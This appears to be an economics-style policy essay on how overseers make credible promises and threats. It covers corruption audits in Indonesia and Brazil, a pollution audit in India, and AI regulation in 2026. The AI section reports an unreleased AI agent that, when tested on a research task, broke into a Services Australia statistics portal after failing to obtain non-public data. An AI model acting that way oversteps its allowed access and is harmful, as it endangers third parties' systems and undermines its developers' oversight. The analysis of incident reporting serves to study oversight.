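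Under the best policy in the illustration, the overseer investigates about 5.2% of officials without a complaint and 50% of those with one. The rate for officials without a complaint matters far more than the rate for those with one. If the overseer investigated every official with a complaint, it could still deter corruption by investigating 5.4% of those without one.

The example assumes that investigations don't hurt honest officials and that nobody gains by accusing them. If some accusers are malicious and officials differ from one another, the number of complaints under a single policy doesn't indicate how much corruption there is. Comparing policies that keep the two rates in proportion can still put bounds on the amount.

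British accounting regulation offers a possible example. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated companies' accounts only after complaints. It then began to investigate a number of companies each year whether or not anyone had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) report in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, an earlier version of their paper, that complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. A company's own auditor is the natural person to complain, and the change may have made auditors safer in doing so, because an investigation no longer implied a complaint. But European countries were unifying their accounting standards at the same time, which may also have affected complaints, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only a suggestive anecdote.

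Their policy also requires commitment, because investigating officials nobody has complained about looks wasteful when everybody is honest. They suggest scrambling the complaints before the overseer sees them. If a survey program changed about one in ten "not corrupt" answers to "corrupt", an overseer who investigated half of the flagged officials would follow roughly the best policy without knowing which flags were real. The overseer could no longer skip only the false flags, but would still be tempted to skip all of them once corruption had stopped.

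### Leaving some cases to judgement

Self-reports raise a different problem. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies an overseer that asks an agent for information the overseer can't check, when the agent wants the same decision whatever the truth is. Suppose an auditor asks each bank whether it is sound or weak, then gives it a score between 0 and 1. Every bank wants a high score. If the auditor commits fully to a scoring rule, both answers must be worth the same to a bank, or every bank will give the one worth more. But then no bank has a reason to tell the truth instead of answering at random. In the worst case, the auditor does no better than if it hadn't asked.

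Suppose a computer decides half of the cases, giving a score of 1 to any bank that answers "sound" and 0 to any that answers "weak". A person decides the other half and gives each bank the score she thinks it deserves. If banks give different answers at all, the only stable pattern is that sound banks answer "weak" and weak banks answer "sound". A sound bank then gets 0 from the computer and 1 from the person, and a weak bank gets the reverse. If the person could learn any less from the answers, her scores for the two answers would be closer together, and every bank would prefer to answer "sound" to get the computer's score of 1.

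The person learns everything, but the computer gives every bank the wrong score. Letting the computer decide more cases reduces this error. If it decides 95% of them, its scores for the two answers need to differ by only about 0.05 to offset the person's influence. Iakovlev finds that the safest degree of commitment is never complete, but can be as close to complete as the overseer likes.

The guarantee can match the best result available under full commitment when there are only two possible facts to learn, but generally not when there are more. In an insurance example with three types of customer, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 if it asks nothing, 0.23 with the best guarantee, and 0.27 under full commitment if customers answer as the insurer hopes.

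The guarantee doesn't cover the case where every agent gives the same answer, which partial commitment can't prevent. This is a large exclusion because a regulator has good reason to expect every bank to call itself sound. The model also leaves out conduct. It supports giving an overseer some discretion in interpreting reports, but not in deciding whether to pay a promised reward.

### When nobody can see how strong the promise is

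Agents may not know that an overseer has strong reasons to keep its word. For instance, a government agency may know that it would face a heavy legal penalty for breaking a contract, while its suppliers don't. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, finds that such hidden commitment power may be worthless.

Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. After he lends the money, she either repays it with interest or lets a court seize her collateral. If everyone knows her collateral is large, she can credibly offer 50% and earns 0.25. If everyone knows it is worth only 0.1, she can credibly offer about 9% and earns 0.08.

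When only the borrower knows the value, both kinds of borrower might offer 50% interest. If 80% of borrowers are reliable, the investor lends only 0.2. Reliable borrowers repay and earn 0.10, while unreliable ones default and earn 0.30. But a reliable borrower could offer slightly less than 20% instead. An investor who trusted her would lend nearly as much as before, and she would earn about 0.16. An unreliable borrower wouldn't want to make this offer, because she never pays the interest and would get a slightly smaller loan. The investor can therefore infer that whoever makes it is reliable.

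This inference rules out the 50% arrangement, and Li proves that the same is true of every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others don't. Reliable borrowers can't settle at 20% either, because unreliable ones would then copy them. All borrowers therefore offer about 9% and earn 0.08, as they would if they were all known to be unreliable. In this example, even the investor does worse than under the 50% arrangement.

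The result applies to a single deal in which only the party making the promise knows how tempted she will be to break it. It also depends on people assuming that an unexpected offer comes from someone who could gain by making it. If suppliers don't randomize their responses, Li extends the result to public procurement, where breaking a contract destroys value. Earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, so a regulator with a long public record may avoid the problem.

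An overseer without such a record can make its promises more believable by improving the worst case that agents can imagine. A law that imposes a minimum penalty on every agency that breaks its contracts makes all of their promises more believable. Raising the penalty only for agencies that were already reliable does nothing if suppliers can't tell which those are. Public ratings help in a similar way. In Li's model, everyone in a rating band gets the terms that suit its least reliable member. Promises that rest on internal memoranda, as the EPA's low inspection priority did, seem especially vulnerable to worst-case assumptions, because outsiders can't easily judge what it would take to cancel them.

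The table compares how well each device holds up when the overseer learns about an agent's conduct, its type or the world.

| Device | News about conduct | News about type | News about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or contract | Works if the rule names the violation and the proof it requires | Stops the overseer from acting on mere distrust | Keeps outdated terms in force unless the rule provides for the finding |
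| Delegation | Keeps inspections going when few firms cheat | Helps if the official doesn't care who gets the reward | An official with the wrong priorities may respond too little to large shocks |
| Reputation | Works if other agents can see why the overseer withdrew the reward | Holds while the temptation is small compared with future compliance | Breaks after a large enough discovery, unless outsiders can verify it |
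| Less information | Harmful, because the overseer needs this evidence | Works if agents are honest enough on average | Dangerous, because the overseer may miss a warning |
| Some investigations without complaints | Protects the people who report misconduct | Little direct help | Little direct help |
| Some cases left to judgement | Outside the model | Can draw out what agents know about themselves | Can draw out what agents know, if it doesn't affect what they want |

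## Evidence from audits of officials and firms

A credible promise or threat is useful only if it changes how officials and firms behave. Field evidence, mostly from government audits in Indonesia and Brazil, suggests that it does. It is less clear that overseers respond to misconduct as they say they will.

### Promising an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its local government usually spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road.

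The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly check their project. Olken randomly assigned audits by subdistrict instead of by village, because news of the auditors would have reached neighbouring villages.

To measure theft, engineers dug holes in each finished road and checked how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Since every builder loses some material, he also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

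About 28% of the money reported for the road was missing in villages without a promised audit, compared with 19% in villages with one. The estimated effect is a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Including connected works such as culverts raises the estimate to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3. One version of the estimate for the road alone is 4.8 points, mainly because it leaves out some subdistricts. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight points.

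Olken took steps to make the threat of an audit believable. The audit agency wrote to the villages it planned to visit, and its auditors checked one village in each subdistrict during construction. They then wrote again to say they would visit all the audit villages once the roads were finished. Olken's engineers took their measurements before these final visits. He found no significant difference between villages that had received an early visit and those still waiting for their first. So officials seem to have stolen less because they expected an audit, not because auditors had corrected them.

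This is what inspection models predict when an overseer commits to inspecting. But the experiment can't show how officials behave when the overseer is free to skip the visits, because officials in every audit village had good reason to expect the auditors.

About a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain, probably because audits seldom produced proof of theft. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, such as an expenses ledger that didn't follow the rules (50% of villages) or missing receipts (17%). Villages with better paperwork did have less money missing, but a missing receipt isn't enough to convict anyone. In Becker and Stigler's terms, the chance of an audit had risen to 100%, but the chance of losing anything by stealing remained much lower.

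The penalties were also mild. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and mainly risked shame at a public meeting and defeat at the next election. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken found that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. This supports the idea that officials behave better when they have something to lose, although the experiment did not assign election dates.

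### Asking villagers to check the accounts

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves. In some villages he sent 300 or 500 invitations to the public meetings where the building team explained its spending. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of his staff read out a summary of the replies. The table shows the effect of each method on missing money, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

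| | Promised audit | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and connected works | −9.1 (4.3) | −3.0 (3.2) | −2.6 (3.2) |
| Materials for the road | −7.8 (5.3) | +1.4 (3.8) | −2.8 (3.4) |
| Unskilled labour on the road | −7.7 (10.8) | −18.7 (9.8) | −9.9 (8.7) |

Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned roughly 140 completed forms per meeting. Neither method clearly reduced total theft. Invitations reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which made up about two thirds of the cost of the road. Olken suggests that people's incentives explain the difference. A common trick was to persuade villagers to work for nothing and then charge the project for their labour, so workers had a stronger personal reason to complain about stolen wages than anyone had to check how much gravel was delivered.

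These results suggest caution about Lambert-Mogiliansky's proposal to rely on users' complaints, which assumes that users know what they have received. In related work, Olken found that villagers were more suspicious where materials were overpriced, but that their suspicions were almost unrelated to missing quantities. Yet overpricing was rare, and nearly all the missing money had supposedly paid for materials and labour that never went into the road.

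The comment forms did reduce missing money where only schools handed them out. Elsewhere, village leaders could give them mainly to their own supporters. An overseer that relies on complaints therefore must stop officials from choosing who can complain about them.

### What Brazilian mayors learned from audits

In Brazil's audit programme, a public lottery decides which municipalities the federal auditors visit. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the audit reports to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who couldn't. The first-term mayors misappropriated a 27% smaller share of federal money, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality.

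Mayors weren't randomly assigned to first or second terms, and those in their second may be better politicians or more practised at stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared places where the incumbent had narrowly won the previous election with places where he had narrowly lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. The difference remained each time. They can't rule out that mayors learn to steal, but learning alone wouldn't easily explain why the difference was large (9 percentage points) in places without local media and small in places with them. The difference may be small where there are local media because reporters deter second-term mayors too.

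For a first-term mayor, the next term works like the premium in Becker and Stigler's model, since he loses it if voters catch him and turn against him. The prospect of another term affected only some conduct. First-term and second-term mayors didn't differ in violations that voters were less likely to notice, which included some forms of corruption as well as mismanagement. First-term mayors were also much more likely to attract federal funding for public works, especially as elections approached. The prospect of re-election seems to encourage visible activity and discourage the more visible kinds of misconduct, but it seems to have no effect on the best-hidden kinds. The study doesn't show whether voters deter theft by sticking to a rule or by looking for the better candidate.

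Because the lottery has drawn some municipalities more than once, researchers can also measure how an audit affects later conduct. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* compares municipalities audited for the first time with those audited before, using lotteries held between 2006 and 2013. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the municipalities they had audited before. The estimated fall in mismanagement was only 2.3%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

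This comparison is unusual because an earlier audit doesn't raise the risk of another one. An audited municipality is exempt for several lotteries, so a mayor who knew the exact odds would have felt safer for a while. But mayors didn't know the odds, because the government held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on its budget. An audit may therefore have persuaded a mayor that audits were more common than he had thought.

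News of audits in neighbouring municipalities had a similar effect. For each neighbour audited, corruption was 7.5% lower in municipalities with an AM radio station and 10.4% lower in those with local television. Without local media, a neighbour's audit made no detectable difference. Mayors' responses to audits they had merely heard about would be hard to explain if audits worked only by removing corrupt mayors or correcting procedures.

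Audits also raised the likelihood of a later police operation or conviction by about 20%, and a conviction for misconduct bars a mayor from office for at least five years. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* fits a model of mayors and voters to the data and attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal penalties and much less to elections. That figure depends on the model, but it suggests that court sanctions can deter officials whom voters would have forgiven.

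In the same model, raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term ones. Giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits would have only a modest effect. Some mayors would hear of many audits and become more cautious, while others would hear of few and relax, and under Bayes' rule these changes in belief average out. Publicity helps much more if mayors initially underestimate the risk.

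### Announced lotteries and predictable audits

Brazil's audit agency has also tested a temporary increase in audit risk. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. According to the summary in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The announcement resembles Lambert-Mogiliansky's rule of naming a group in advance and checking part of it at random, except that she applies the rule to the services of one official. The experiment provides no evidence about places that weren't on the list, where her model predicts that theft would continue.

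The effect of an audit doesn't always last. The same summary describes work on Puerto Rico by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, who compared municipalities whose audit reports came out just before an election with those whose reports came out afterwards. Corruption was significantly lower in the first group, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds of audits.

One possible reason is that mayors in Puerto Rico, unlike mayors in Brazil, could predict when they would be audited. They may have behaved well only when an audit was near, like the firms in Varas and colleagues' model. Another possibility is that opportunists behaved well for the audit that voters would see, won re-election and then went back to stealing. In that case, the reports deterred corruption for one term without helping voters to find honest mayors.

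### Auditors whom the firm pays

Government staff carried out all the audits described above, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, and the plants reduced their pollution.

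Pollution limits were the same for both groups of plants, so a regulator can sometimes strengthen an existing rule by changing whom the auditor has to please. This fits Khalil and Lawarree's finding about auditors who collude easily. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also improved detection without changing how firmly the regulator had committed to punishing the violations auditors found.

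### Mayors who steal but get things done

Better detection deters a politician only if somebody acts on the findings. Ferraz and Finan report from their earlier work on the Brazilian audits that voters punish corrupt politicians when their corruption becomes public. Yet Brazilians have a phrase, *rouba mas faz*, for a politician who steals but gets things done. In the 2008 local elections, the mayors of 20 state capitals ran again and all won, although 19 had been under investigation for corruption.

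In *Reelecting Corrupt Incumbents in Exchange for Public Goods*, Pereira and Melo examined whether spending on public services protects corrupt mayors. They studied the 2000 and 2004 elections in the state of Pernambuco, with full data on 82 mayors who ran again. Their main measure of corruption was the number of complaints against a mayor that the state's audit court had confirmed.

They estimate that each confirmed complaint reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 29%, and that higher spending on services such as schools, health and transport improved it. Corruption did the most electoral damage to mayors who spent little. For mayors who spent more than about $250 per resident, compared with an average of $213, the effect of corruption was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

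Voters rewarded mayors for spending they could see, and a mayor who spent enough may have kept their support even after the audit court exposed him for stealing. If so, the prospect of re-election encouraged mayors to build clinics but did little to deter them from stealing.

The evidence is weak, however. The estimate of how much spending reduces the effect of corruption is only about as large as its standard error. With 82 mayors, the failure to detect an effect at high levels of spending is weak evidence that there is none. Mayors also influenced their own spending, and another factor, such as a strong local economy, may have both increased budgets and satisfied voters. When Pereira and Melo measured corruption by the irregularities found in random election-year audits, the results were in the same direction but were statistically significant in only one of four versions, and only by a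 lenient standard.

Pereira and Melo offer two explanations. Voters may knowingly accept some theft in return for public services, or they may take a new school as evidence that the accusations are false, since they can see the school but know about the theft only from reports and rumours. Better information could change voters' minds only under the second explanation. Separating the two would take data on individual voters, which Pereira and Melo didn't have.

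Surveys suggest that voters do not accept corruption in exchange for results. Winters and Weitz-Shapiro gave people across Brazil short descriptions of imaginary politicians and asked how likely a voter would be to support them. Pereira and Melo report that respondents strongly opposed corrupt politicians, even those who got things done.

But voters may treat their own mayor differently from a hypothetical one. In *Norms versus Action*, Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019) found that voters in Pernambuco said they would punish a hypothetical mayor for wrongdoing in his accounts. Yet learning that auditors had found such wrongdoing by their real mayor had no detectable effect on how they voted.

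This finding counts against treating voters' stated intentions as a promise. It also roughly matches the prediction by Levine and colleagues that voters who can't commit will treat exposed and unexposed politicians alike. But a real mayor has a party, a record and an opponent, which may give voters good reasons to keep him that a hypothetical case leaves out. The difference between what voters say and what they do therefore doesn't prove that they went back on a threat they had meant to carry out.

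### What officials do instead

When an audit makes some practices risky, some officials look for alternatives. In the Indonesian experiment, auditors examined the accounts and the road but not the list of workers. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others (standard error 6). For relatives of village government officials, the difference was 8 points (standard error 3.4). These effects are large, because only about 30% of all households had a member who worked on the road for pay.

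Olken leans towards the view that jobs for relatives replaced some of the stolen money, though he considers the evidence only suggestive. Relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. If officials who expected an audit had hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, they should also have hired more people with many social ties, but the audits had no clear effect on that.

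Olken found that the audits mainly changed what villages actually spent on materials and labour, not what they reported spending. This suggests that officials did more than tidy up their accounts, though the separate estimates for actual and reported spending aren't statistically significant.

An anti-corruption drive can make officials avoid decisions that merely look suspicious. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (Manso, 2026) studies how local governments sold land during the campaign that Xi Jinping began in late 2012. Officials could hold an ordinary auction or use a "listing", in which firms submit bids over about ten working days before any final auction. Listings are easier to rig, because officials can delay approving a favored firm's rivals until bidding has begun, but a listing isn't necessarily corrupt.

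Manso estimates that corruption indictments in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, made it 1.2 percentage points less likely to sell any land by listing in the same month. Over the five months around an indictment, the cumulative reduction was 7.8 points. The average price of land rose by nearly 7%. Manso concludes that officials gave up some corrupt sales and became warier of using listings even for land that they could properly have sold by listing or otherwise.

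This resembles the over-accountability that Gersen and Stephenson describe. In this case the public probably gained, since land sold for more. The same caution would hurt the public if the option that looked suspicious were the better one. Manso's estimates rest on statistical adjustment rather than an experiment. They concern how officials sold land, so they can't show whether the campaign also made officials delay worthwhile projects.

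### Credibility without extra detection

Very few of these studies change how much agents believe a threat or promise without also changing the chance of detection. Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% and made the threat believable at the same time. The experiment in Gujarat made auditors more accurate. The comparison of mayors is between first-term and second-term mayors, who differ in what they have to lose.

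The comparison of Brazilian municipalities with and without an earlier audit comes closest, because both groups faced the same audit lottery. But mayors may have learned either to expect more audits or that courts and police act on the findings, and only the second would be a lesson about the overseer's commitment. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* estimates a model of each kind of learning, and the two fit the data about equally well.

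These studies also include no case in which an overseer promised a reward for visible activity, learned something unwelcome about the agent and then had to decide whether to give it. An experiment could come close. An agency could promise the same audit to every village and next year's road grant to every village that passed. A published contract would oblige it to pay in a randomly chosen half of the villages, while in the rest it could refuse for any reason after seeing the results. Auditors would be equally likely to catch theft in both groups, so any difference in missing money would measure the effect of the commitment itself.

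## Visible safety measures and regulatory promises in AI development

Governments that regulate AI have to make promises and threats while they are still learning what the technology can do, and some of those commitments have already changed. The agent here is the developer, and the overseer is a state, a national government or the EU. Visible activity includes publishing a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them, and a system card, which reports the tests of a particular model. Developers can also invite outside evaluators and report incidents. Hidden misconduct could include skipping a test, withholding a bad result or not reporting an incident.

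The reward is usually milder treatment rather than money, such as permission to release a model, a smaller penalty or lighter rules. Like the EPA's low inspection priority, milder treatment does more damage if a careless company gets it, so an overseer that stops trusting a developer has a reason to withdraw it.

### Lapses the developer doesn't know about

A developer may not know what its own AI system has done. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that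 the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the breaches accidental. That may be a little generous, since OpenAI chose to test the model without the usual safeguards of a public one. But nobody at the company seems to have wanted the breaches, so the threat of a penalty couldn't have deterred them the way it deters bribery. A penalty can only give the company a reason to take precautions beforehand and look for problems afterwards.

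According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents that affected them.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to how safe it is. Suppose a careful developer has 2 incidents a year and finds 90% of them, while a careless one has 10 and finds 10%. The careful developer reports 1.8 a year on average and the careless one reports 1, so an overseer that rewarded companies for reporting fewer incidents would favor the careless one. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had searched.

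### How long Australia waited

Emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament, together with its public announcement, give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
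| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of the first 54 days, but the next 29 are harder to excuse. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. A company that kept quiet might have escaped all the criticism that followed.

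In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Anthony Albanese severely criticized both the delay and OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. His government set up a task force, which is considering, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. Yet Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy describing the impact as "relatively minor". Other developers could conclude from this either that they should report sooner or that they shouldn't report at all.

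The overseer had its own reasons to keep the breach quiet. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. The portal was already offline, so publication would no longer have helped anyone attack it. An agency that negotiates over publicity with the company it is investigating may protect both of them from embarrassment while other organisations miss a warning they could have used.

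### Did disclosure bring on the investigation?

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

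Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If Walker is right, that disclosure can't have caused the investigation. Other accounts date it less exactly. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the FTC opened it "this summer", and Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper report that it had been going on for months.

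Disclosure may still have made the investigation worse for the companies, because investigators can use a company's own incident reports to decide what to ask for. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC later demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards.

Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the investigation also covers METR, an outside evaluator of developers' models. Questioning an evaluator is a sensible way to find out what developers knew. But if evaluators come to expect legal demands whenever they work with a developer, some may decline the work or write less down. Overseers would then lose one of their few sources of evidence that the developer doesn't control.

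### What to promise firms that report

A small invented example shows how much leniency a regulator has to offer. A company has found an incident that nobody else knows about. If it reports the incident, it pays a penalty R. If it says nothing, the regulator finds out anyway with probability q and the company pays a larger penalty S. It reports if

R ≤ qS.

If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a concealed incident and the penalty for concealment is 100, the penalty for a reported incident can be no more than 5. Otherwise, concealment has the lower expected penalty.

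The company also has to find an incident before it can report it. Suppose searching costs 3 per incident found. If the regulator treats honest ignorance leniently, with a penalty of 20, a company that doesn't search expects to pay only 1 per incident, so it won't search even if reported incidents carry no penalty. If the regulator penalizes a failure to search as harshly as concealment, not searching costs an average of 5 per incident, and the company will search and report as long as the penalty for a reported incident is no more than 2.

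Leniency weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. The company never expects to lose more than 5 per incident, so it won't spend 10 to prevent one, even if each does 50 in harm. To fix this, the regulator has to raise its chance of finding out about incidents that companies don't report. If it only raised the penalty for reported incidents, companies would stop searching for them. If outside audits raised the chance of finding out to 40%, the regulator could charge up to 37 for a reported incident and companies would still search and report.

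A regulator's promise to be lenient with companies that report problems is time-inconsistent. Once a company has reported, the regulator no longer needs to be lenient to get the information. It has also learned something unwelcome about the company, probably while the public is angry. Australia hadn't promised OpenAI anything, so it broke no promise when it considered a criminal investigation. But a government that wants other developers to come forward needs to settle the terms before the next case.

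A workable promise would cap by law the penalty for any incident that a company reports by a deadline. The cap would not cover concealment, false statements or deliberately skipped tests, because ordinary penalties can deter a company from knowing misconduct. The regulator also shouldn't promise that a report will leave its safety decisions unchanged. If a report reveals that a model is dangerous, the regulator has to be free to restrict the model while still capping the penalty.

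Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI has said it would welcome. A legal duty would help mainly by making silence itself an offence, which raises S, but it would not change q. In a case like the Medicare breach, the government would still depend on the company to discover and admit the problem.

The starting point of the deadline also matters. Under a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened. This would rule out a delay like OpenAI's 29 days but not the 54 days before it, and the deadline never begins for a company that doesn't look for incidents.

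The Medicare breach might not count as a critical incident. Hunton's summary gives as examples harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The model in the Medicare breach copied aggregate health statistics and, as far as anyone has reported, did neither. Such narrow definitions spare regulators many trivial reports, but they also leave out minor incidents that everyone could learn from while little harm has been done.

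### Two promises that changed in 2026

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow rules on matters like testing and human oversight. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules were due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in the National Law Review.

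The European Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. This was a reasonable ground for delay, and it concerned outside circumstances rather than any particular company. But the original act set fixed dates. Although it provided for periodic reviews, and legislators can always amend a law, no clause made the start date depend on the standards. A company that read the act in 2024 couldn't have worked out that late standards would mean more time. Companies that waited got an extra 16 months after others had already paid to prepare, so more may wait at the next deadline.

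In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up with them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will overtake it.

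Anthropic had provided for revision up to a point. Its board could change the policy as long as the company published the changes, and earlier versions had already mentioned that it might relax its safeguards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones, so a careful reader could have seen that competition might weaken the pledge. But these provisions set out how the policy could be changed without fixing the changes in advance. The competitive pressure was also foreseeable in 2023, so the case looks more like Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example than a response to surprising evidence. The pledge was easy to make when no pause was expected and became harder to keep as the models improved.

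The two changes affect trust differently. The EU kept its rules and postponed them to new dates that anyone can check. Anthropic's new condition depends partly on the size of its lead, which outsiders can't easily verify. If Anthropic continues development when its safeguards have fallen behind, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the policy allowed this.

### A voluntary accord and a binding audit

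On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to let an outside auditor or evaluator assess both, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal duties. It has been described as "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

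Illinois had taken a different approach nearly three months earlier. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that earlier laws in California and New York mostly rely on developers' own reports, while Illinois also requires independent audits.

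| | White House accord | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Outside audits | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Every year from 2028 |
| Who hires the auditor | The company | The company |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The state's emergency agency and attorney general, with a redacted version for the public |
| Sanction for breaking it | None in the accord | Civil action by the attorney general |

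If the companies keep to the accord, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires any. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a meeting on 3 December at which the companies agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Outsiders can check these promises, at least in part, by seeing whether each company has an auditor on 31 December.

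It is much less clear what an auditor's findings would lead to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem, but nobody outside the company has to learn of it. The government hasn't specified what it will do in return either. The implied reward for the companies is being left to "self-policing", a term that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) attributes to Trump. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks about 120 days after its creation on 4 October, but the accord doesn't specify what would happen if the report were alarming.

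Illinois's law is a stronger commitment, but it lets each large developer write its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the company is following it. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a company may change its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So a developer that no longer wanted to keep a promise to pause could remove it and pass its next audit. The law is still useful because it makes a promise hard to break secretly, and an overseer who learns that a promise has been withdrawn can respond.

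In both arrangements the company hires the auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which the plants no longer chose or paid them. Illinois would have to add something similar to get the same protection. The state does ban material false statements about catastrophic risk from January 2027, a year before the audits start, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. That gives companies something to lose, but only if someone discovers that a report was misleading.

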